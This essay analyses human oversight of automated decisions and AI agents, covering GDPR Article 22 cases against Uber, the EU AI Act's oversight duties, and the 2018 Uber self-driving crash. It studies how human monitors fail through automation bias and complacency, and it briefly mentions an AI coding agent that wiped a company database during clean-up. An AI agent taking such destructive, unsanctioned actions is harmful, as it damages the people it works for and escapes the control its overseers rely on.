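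The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview before closing the driver's account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

Uber lost because it could not show that the people in Kraków made any difference by reading the files. The court did not find that they had ignored them. A company that relies on human review therefore needs to keep evidence of it from the start. The interview is fairly weak evidence, since an employee can hold one after already making the decision, but it gave the driver a chance to say something that was not in the file.

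According to Metikoš, the court also ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons, and ruled that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for not complying, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

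In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber would appeal. The company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

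The Dutch authority counted these temporary suspensions as significant decisions because a blocked driver earns nothing, though an engineer would probably class them as reversible and let an agent impose them without human approval. Blocking first can stop a driver from cheating more passengers while the case awaits review, and the GDPR allows national law to authorise automated decisions to detect fraud if that law includes safeguards. Without such a law or another exception, a quick review afterwards does not make the suspension lawful.

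### The test for a real human part

EU guidelines on Article 22, as Metikoš summarises them, require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to be involved, and not just symbolically. BDK Advokati adds that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the Uber ruling shows that the organisation needs evidence of what the reviewer did. Together, these sources suggest a four-part test: authority, information, competence and actual use of discretion.

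Suppose a council's AI agent proposes to stop a tenant's housing benefit because £3,000 has appeared in her bank account, and an officer called Marta has to approve the decision. If Marta can stop the payments on her own but needs a manager's signature to continue them, she has authority only to accept the agent's proposal. If her screen shows "fraud risk 87%" and nothing else, she has no basis for disagreeing. She needs to see the bank entry and the tenant's explanation that a friend has repaid an old loan. She also has to know that a repaid loan is not income, and that the agent tends to confuse the two.

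Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complain that organisations often call for a human in the loop without settling what that person should know. A reviewer may understand benefits but not how the software fails, or the reverse. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on automated decisions, also recommends that the review be timely. If Marta reaches the case after the rent is due, a correct decision may come too late to prevent arrears.

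Whether Marta uses her discretion is the hardest part to establish, because a high approval rate proves little by itself. Her written reasons would help a court, but the council could learn more by placing files with known errors among the real ones and measuring what share of them she stops. None of the courts in these cases had such a figure.

### British, Californian and EU wording

The UK has put part of this test into a statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. This resembles the CJEU's concern with lenders who draw strongly on a score. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*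 advised companies to watch for secondary legislation on its meaning and for guidance the UK regulator planned to publish in spring 2026.

The Act also widened the legal grounds for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, as the National Law Review explains, but kept the stricter rules for sensitive data. A British lender whose human reviewer is merely nominal has therefore made an automated decision. Such a decision is usually allowed, but the lender must give the applicant safeguards such as the chance to contest it. A German lender in the same position needs one of the three exceptions.

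California's privacy regulator is more specific. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which received final approval in September 2025, cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions on matters such as lending, housing and employment. A business avoids them only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Marta's 87% screen would fail this test, and her employer could have known that before any court case.

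In late 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. On a strict reading of "necessary", the exception might otherwise not apply in such cases. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included the change. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* described the package's two halves as having "diverged sharply", with a provisional deal on the AI half since 7 May. Article 22 was still unchanged that June.

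### Green's case against relying on reviewers

A reviewer who passes all four parts of the legal test may still not notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency could not defend relying on an unreliable fraud detector alone, but it can if an officer checks the results. When a result is wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer.

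Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Green and Yiling Chen. In one, published in 2019, online participants predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. Their predictions were worse than the score alone, even though they could see it, and they could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges and never met a defendant, so the experiment is limited evidence about hearings. It is more relevant to approval by a reviewer who sees a summary and a number, which is a common arrangement.

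Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) warns against over-reliance, citing VioGén, a system Spain uses to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, the system had classified 14 as at low or non-specific risk. Its predictions failed badly in these cases, but we can't tell from them how often police officers doubted a rating, or whether they would have done better without one.

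Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose Marta's council reviews 1,000 proposals to stop a benefit, of which 100 are mistaken. The officers catch 30 of the mistakes but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct proposals, so the number of wrong outcomes rises from 100 to 115. Review may still be worthwhile, because losing the rent money is usually worse for a tenant than an undue payment is for a council. Leaving aside the officers' time, it is worthwhile here if a wrongful stoppage does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment. A council that has never measured these rates cannot know whether its own reviews are worthwhile.

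Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. A warning to staff about automation bias, like the one that accompanies the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, would hardly count as such evidence. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification democratically. Biber similarly thinks that oversight alone cannot legitimise a system, which must also be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

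Requiring proof in advance shifts the burden to the party that can run the tests. It would have forced someone to ask, before any driver lost an account, what Uber's two employees contributed. But a public body can approve a report without scrutiny, just as an officer can with a file. The test results also go out of date as the caseload and the software change. Green's proposal is for government, and private companies have no comparable public process, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from them.

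### Dignity, reasons and a hearing

Catching errors is only one reason for human review. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, OQ would have had a complaint even if her score had been accurate.

An Italian court went furthest in this direction. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and it sent thousands to the wrong places. Biber recounts that some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. In September 2019 the administrative court of Lazio held that even perfect software can never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgment, a position that no measurement of accuracy could refute. But the position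 does not specify how much human judgment is enough, and an official who deals with thousands of transfers in a week will not give much to each.

Explanation and appeal are more concrete benefits. Metikoš observes that people cannot contest a decision if they do not know the grounds for it. They also need somebody to contest it with. Biber adds that human decision-makers can forgive trivial mistakes. A clerk can overlook a misspelled name or a wrong date on a benefit form, while a program might reject the claim.

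These arguments answer Green only in part, because an official can be courteous, give reasons and still miss the error. They also do little to justify approval itself. The three drivers who won in Amsterdam never heard from the reviewers, so whatever the reviewers did in Kraków gave the drivers no reasons and did nothing for their dignity. An interview, a written explanation and an appeal would have helped them, and the GDPR's exceptions allow some of these to come after the decision.

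A hearing may also improve accuracy. If software flags a driver for taking a long detour, the reviewer sees the same map the software used and will probably agree with the flag. The driver may know that the direct road was closed. A developer who approves a database command usually has no such person to ask. But an agent that proposes to close an account, refuse a loan or stop a benefit could ask the person affected for an explanation and give the answer to the reviewer before the decision.

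## The EU AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

When someone challenges an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, a court examines afterwards whether a human really took part. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts earlier, with the company that builds the system. Article 14 requires this company, the provider, to design a "high-risk" AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. It is mostly up to the deployer whether those people approve anything. Article 14 makes approval a condition for acting only in the case of biometric identification.

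### What the provider must build in

Suppose a furniture retailer buys an agent to handle applications for warehouse jobs, and a recruiter called Ilse has to oversee it. Under the official text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, the provider must give her suitable "human-machine interface tools", in practice screens and controls. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore not supposed to make up for a badly built product, which partly answers Green's worry that it helps justify the use of flawed software.

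The third paragraph requires the measures to fit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could meet part of its duty by instructing the retailer to "have a trained recruiter check every rejection". The retailer would then have to give a recruiter time for the checks.

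The fourth paragraph lists what Ilse must be able to do:

- understand what the agent can and cannot do, for example that it reads foreign diplomas badly, and watch for signs that something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, so that she knows whether a score of 64 is really better than a 62;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
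- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These are all abilities, and the provider has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider has complied even if Ilse has every one of them and never overrides anything. Awareness of automation bias is an odd item because a provider can't ensure that someone has it. An on-screen warning is the obvious measure, but hiding the agent's score until Ilse has rated a few applicants herself would probably do more.

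The power to disregard an output suits a system that makes recommendations. A recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's output may be an email that has already been sent. Ilse can reverse a rejection by writing again, but she can't recall a message that disclosed an applicant's health condition to the wrong person. One could argue that Article 14 implicitly requires an approval point before any irreversible action, since otherwise the overseer never has the power the article describes. The link to autonomy in Article 14's third paragraph supports that reading. But a court could rely on the words "appropriate and proportionate" to reject it, and no court will have to decide before the duty applies.

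Using the stop button when an agent is halfway through a task is not always safe. Grigorev stopped his coding agent's first run in time but lost the database in the clean-up that followed.

### When two people must agree

The article's fifth paragraph requires a human in the loop, in the strict sense, for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera to a list of names. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

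The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both will miss only 9%. If the second reviewer just accepts the first one's approval, the figure stays at 30%. Legislators can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match can get someone arrested or deported.

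The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a related rule for police who use an AI system to search recorded material for a suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system and delete the personal data. The authorisation covers the use of the system in an investigation, not each match, so it is closer to advance authorisation than to approval, although it can come after the search has begun. Police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

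### The deployer's part

Article 26 also sets out deployers' general duties. The retailer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system.

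The GDPR sources suggest a four-part test. Article 26 of the AI Act covers authority and competence, and Article 14 should supply the information. Neither covers the fourth part, the actual use of discretion, which Uber could not prove. A retailer could appoint a well-trained recruiter, give her the power to overrule the agent, and have her review none of its decisions for a month. The retailer might be in breach of its monitoring duties, but not because any single rejection lacked a human decision.

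In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the human overseer will be, and that at many companies it is usually someone already on staff. Some firms have brought back former senior staff, who at least know the work, as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also recounts a report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. The Act requires overseers to be natural persons, but a tired overseer with 300 files to check has the same temptation to let AI do the work.

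### New dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

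A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Providers also need standards to spell out what "effectively" means, because the word is so open. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the new law, would have linked the starting date to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates, so Article 14 will apply to Ilse's agent in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

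Article 14 may not apply to every such agent, though. Systems already on the market when the duties start need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If one unit was on the market by then, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A provider could sell its first screening agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without complying with Article 14. How much this exemption helps providers depends on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model may rank the same applicants differently, and agent providers replace their models often.

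The European Union also softened a duty that covers agents of every kind. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who operate AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but the Act now requires very little of someone who approves the actions of a coding or shopping agent.

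### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Kowalski (2026), in a law firm's summary titled *AI Act*, expected a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. Separate guidance on how to meet Articles 14 and 26 is to follow.

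Annex III is an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. It covers Marta's benefits agent and an agent that scores borrowers. The European Commission also gives the example of a tutoring platform that suspends any tutor whose score stays below four out of five for three weeks, which is close to what Uber did to its drivers. The list does not cover Grigorev's coding agent, Dana's publishing agent or, according to the Commission, an application that plans business trips. A coding agent could still be high-risk if its provider intended it to be, for example, a safety component of a power grid.

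The Act classifies a system by its purpose, not by the damage its tools can do. So an agent that can erase a company's records in nine seconds may need no human oversight under the Act, while one that ranks students for a summer job does. Purpose was a reasonably good guide to potential harm when software only gave advice, but an agent with a password can do serious harm while working on a task that isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In the list's favour, providers can tell in advance whether it covers their systems, and the Commission must review it every year and can add new uses.

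A system that doesn't profile people can escape the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves something a human has finished, or detects patterns in past decisions. But under the draft, the European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together, so a provider couldn't divide a hiring agent into six harmless-looking modules and claim the exemption for each. The provider also "cannot exempt" a system simply by requiring a person to take part. Article 22 of the GDPR gives companies an incentive to add a cheap reviewer. The AI Act avoids that incentive, at least for classification.

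If a provider presents its general-purpose agent as useful for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose, and the agent as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Most providers will presumably respond by explicitly excluding recruitment in all their materials. A retailer that ignores the exclusion and has the agent rank job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. That seems fair, but the retailer is poorly placed to redesign another company's interface.

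The amending law mentions "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, as an example of emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover. This helps these bodies fill in their applications but does not explain how to oversee an agent.

### An agent that screens, schedules and rejects

Suppose the retailer has 400 applicants for 12 posts. The agent reads the applications, ranks them, invites the top 40, books their interviews and sends rejections to the other 360.

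The agent is high-risk because it ranks job applicants. In the European Commission's example, a ranking system is high-risk even though recruiters have full discretion to override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A tool that only books interviews or only acknowledges applications would be exempt if bought separately. Here both functions are parts of one agent that selects people, so Article 14 covers the whole agent.

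It matters most at the ranking stage, where Ilse needs to know what the scores mean and where they go wrong. If the agent marks people down for gaps in employment, she should be able to see that and correct the scores of parents who stayed at home. There is usually less to oversee at the scheduling stage, though an agent can screen out candidates there without anyone intending it. If it gives away the slot of anyone who doesn't answer within a day, it rejects people who work night shifts. An overseer who sees only a calendar would miss this, so the provider should show her who dropped out and why.

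Article 14 doesn't clearly require human approval for the 360 rejections, even though that is where one would most expect it. A dashboard, a stop button and a way to reopen an application might be enough to comply. The main reason to have Ilse review each rejection is Article 22 of the GDPR, so a retailer could comply fully with the AI Act and still lose a case like the one the Uber drivers brought.

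### Effective at what?

If Ilse spends two minutes on each rejection, she needs 12 hours. Is that effective oversight? *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. The paper calls one version of this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the machine, add a human who lacks it, and expect the strengths of both, but the combination has failures of its own, such as automation bias.

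Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine jobs for a human in the loop. The person may be there to correct mistakes, to take over or shut the system down in an emergency, to give reasons that make a decision legitimate, or to protect the dignity of the people it affects. The person may also be there to bear responsibility, to slow the process down, to help people deal with the system, merely to signal that human values played a part, or to be a "warm body" whose job the law is meant to preserve.

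Whether Ilse's 12 hours are well spent depends on the purpose of her oversight. If her job is to correct mistakes, the retailer should measure how many wrongful rejections she reverses, and 12 hours may be too few. If she is there for emergencies, she needs an alarm and a stop button but doesn't have to open any files, and the retailer should measure how many emails go out before she presses the button. If the aim is to slow the process, a timer that holds each rejection until the next morning would do it without her reading anything. A phone call to the last ten people on the shortlist might do more for applicants' dignity than all 360 reviews. If she is there to bear responsibility, her signature is enough, even if she never catches a mistake.

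These jobs can also conflict. Someone who will take the blame for a bad hire has a reason to follow the ranking, because it is easy to tell a manager that the system scored the candidate highest. That makes them worse at correcting the system's mistakes.

Article 14 partly specifies what oversight is for. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, so merely having a person present would not satisfy it, and the abilities it lists suggest two jobs, correction and responding to emergencies. These jobs need different people, screens and amounts of time, but a provider could design for either and call the result effective. The simplest fix would be to have the provider name the job in the measures it gives the deployer under the third paragraph. A regulator can test a description such as "A recruiter reviews rejections to find qualified applicants whom the agent ranked too low", but not "A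 recruiter oversees the agent".

### Oversight before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the main work of oversight has to happen before the agent acts. They say that reviewing every action destroys the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent, while reviewing patterns from time to time reveals harm only after it has happened. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader, who would gain little over writing the replies herself if she had to approve each one.

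Baum and colleagues propose that she set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It contains rules and constraints, values such as treating students kindly or keeping unpublished work confidential, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. This goes further than authorising the agent in advance through a spending limit or a list of permitted folders, because the agent has to apply her broader purposes to cases she never listed. A manager does something similar with a new employee, but the manager can ask "do you see why this matters?" and rely to some extent on the answer. Baum and colleagues think she has to make explicit to an agent what an employee would pick up from coworkers.

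They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what follows, even without fault, because that person could have taken precautions. They mean a moral duty to explain and respond, not automatic liability for damages. That duty would at least prevent Ilse's employer from saying that nobody decided anything.

Baum and colleagues regard anticipatory oversight as arguably compatible with Article 14. It fits the article's third paragraph well, since a provider can build limits into the agent before selling it. It fits the fourth less easily, because the overseer must be able to monitor and interrupt the system while it is in use. An agenda would not be enough if nobody could interrupt the agent following it, but they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention, with the agenda determining when a person intervenes.

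But somebody has to think of those occasions in advance. Suppose Ilse's agenda tells the agent to reject applicants without a forklift certificate and to ask her about borderline scores. On Tuesday the retailer's website starts dropping the last page of every upload, where most people put their certificates. The agent finds no certificate for 90 applicants and rejects them, as instructed. It isn't uncertain about any of them, so it doesn't ask Ilse. If she looked at that day's rejections, she would probably wonder why 90 people had applied for a forklift job without a certificate.

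She could add an alarm for sudden jumps in the rejection rate, but most likely only after this had happened once. The inspection afterwards would also reveal the fault and improve the next round, but by then some of the 90 would have taken other jobs. Grigorev also had no rule requiring him to look for duplicate servers when he noticed them.

How the person sees the actions also matters. If the agent sent Ilse the 90 files one at a time, she would see a missing certificate each time and might well click "reject" 90 times. She would notice the broken website only if she saw the files together. Rejections can wait, so the agent can easily hold them until five o'clock and show her the whole list with the reasons before anyone receives an email. The research leader's agent can't always do that, since a journalist on a deadline may need the answer by three.

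## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the blame placed on human supervisors

Ilse's agent can hold a batch of rejections until five o'clock, but a self-driving car can't wait, so its supervisor is on the loop and has only seconds to take over if something goes wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Neither the software nor the supervisor braked in time.

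### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of transport accidents and does not assign legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor and camera data. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph.

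| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
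| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driver's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her past movements and predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, even though she had been crossing the road the whole time.

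Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then the collision was unavoidable. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at the software's permitted maximum starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced that speed to about 18 mph, assuming the full braking force was available immediately.

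The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records show her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

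### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

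Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. A tablet then made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver and could run more cars with the same staff. A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

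Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies as pedestrians to teach drivers to look for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The company had therefore relied on its drivers to deal with a common hazard that its software could not handle.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of drivers, and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and thought Uber's managers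 had grown complacent too, since they dropped the second employee when testing was going well.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, each car again carried two people. If a driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Who answered for the death

The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Polk, the prosecutor of another county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona testing (Meyer, 2019).

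Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Vasquez's lawyer answered that with no second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In 2018 she had instead told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no activity. If her lawyers were right, her employer's messages distracted her and Uber deserves more of the blame, but she pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether their account was true.

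Uber paid money, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in suits for damages, so a damages trial about Uber's design could not have used the NTSB's report, the best account of that design.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems often protect the technology's reputation instead, by taking the blame for failures over which they had limited control. A related term for such a person is "liability sponge".

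One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Faulty sensors, confusing alarms and poor training all contributed, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

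The rules helped to produce that result. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so only the pilot can have failed. A legal standard of human approval could similarly shift blame to the human supervisor of an AI agent if it counted the product as safe whenever the product had displayed a request for approval.

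Elish also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way to know about the overdoses because their screens indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down.

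Vasquez fits Elish's concept less well than the Air France pilots do. The pilots tried to save the aircraft and failed, whereas Vasquez wasn't watching, even though she had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. Elish does not claim that Vasquez was blameless, and writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But Vasquez did not control how much depended on her, because Uber had decided that she would work alone and that the car would not brake while it waited for her to act.

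### Can a law require vigilance?

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin uses this problem to object to oversight laws such as the EU's AI Act and a Californian bill that would require a person to approve an AI system's actions in critical infrastructure. Such laws assume that the overseer can stay alert and understand the system, but people lose attention when a system works well most of the time, so they are least ready when it fails. A regulator who requires them to catch the failure anyway is "effectively mandating a breach of duty", and the operator takes the blame for a defect in the system.

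Good evidence supports the premise about attention. The NTSB reviewed research on industrial monitoring and air traffic control, as well as aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a marked safe one.

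Better software can therefore make its supervisor less useful. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in ten, which leaves one unhandled failure every 10,000 miles. An improved version needs intervention only once every 100,000 miles, but its bored driver misses eight failures in ten, which leaves one unhandled failure every 125,000 miles. The improved car is much safer, but after most of its crashes investigators will find that the driver wasn't paying attention.

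Htin's conclusion goes further than this evidence. Negligence law asks for reasonable care, so a lapse that no reasonable person could avoid is not a breach by the driver. The objection works better against a statute that requires the deployer to ensure effective oversight, because the deployer could break that law merely by operating the system. The kind of lapse also matters. Htin treats Vasquez's streaming as a bored brain seeking stimulation, and the NTSB calls her prolonged distraction typical of automation complacency. But the stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Boredom on that trip can't explain why she started streaming, although 73 uneventful trips might have taught her that she could get away with it.

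Htin would keep negligence law but define the precautions more concretely, through three duties.

The deployer would have to design the work around what people can do. A reviewer might record a judgment before seeing the software's, and the software should display its uncertainty. Operators would also need to practise handling failures. Uber gave its drivers some of this practice, using dummies, but the gaze alerts it added later would have helped a driver alone at night more than the training did.

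The developer would have to show that the system is technically robust and that a person can oversee it. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This would help victims who can't inspect the software. However, a company can follow every step of such a framework and still choose a bad design, so a court would also need to examine specific decisions, such as why the car waited a full second without warning anyone.

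The deployer and the developer would share a continuing duty to monitor the system, fix known faults and report serious failures to a central database. This duty fits the Tempe crash best. Uber's drivers kept encountering jaywalkers, and a company required to act on reports of this would have had difficulty defending software that did not account for them.

### Requiring a human, or relying on one

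The self-driving car would have hit Herzberg even if Vasquez had not been in it. An attentive driver probably would have saved her, and a second employee or a gaze alert would have made attention more likely. The harm came from using the supervisor as a substitute for other protection, not from requiring one. Uber's design relied on Vasquez to brake while the software held back from braking and the Volvo's own automatic braking system was off.

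A court can examine that decision and still hold the driver responsible for hers. If a death required both failures, the second doesn't excuse the first. A prosecutor who looks only at the driver will probably find her at fault, because distraction is easy to film and a dangerous braking rule takes months to discover. This suggests that a legal standard should require the deployer to show that the system remains reasonably safe when its supervisor is as inattentive as supervisors usually are.

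That test would be hard to meet with early prototypes, which companies supervise because the software is not yet reliable. But a company can meet it by adding a second person, driving more slowly or keeping independent brakes. After the crash Uber did all three, limiting its test drives to 25 mph.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury considered both the driver's conduct and the car's design in a case about a fatal Tesla crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

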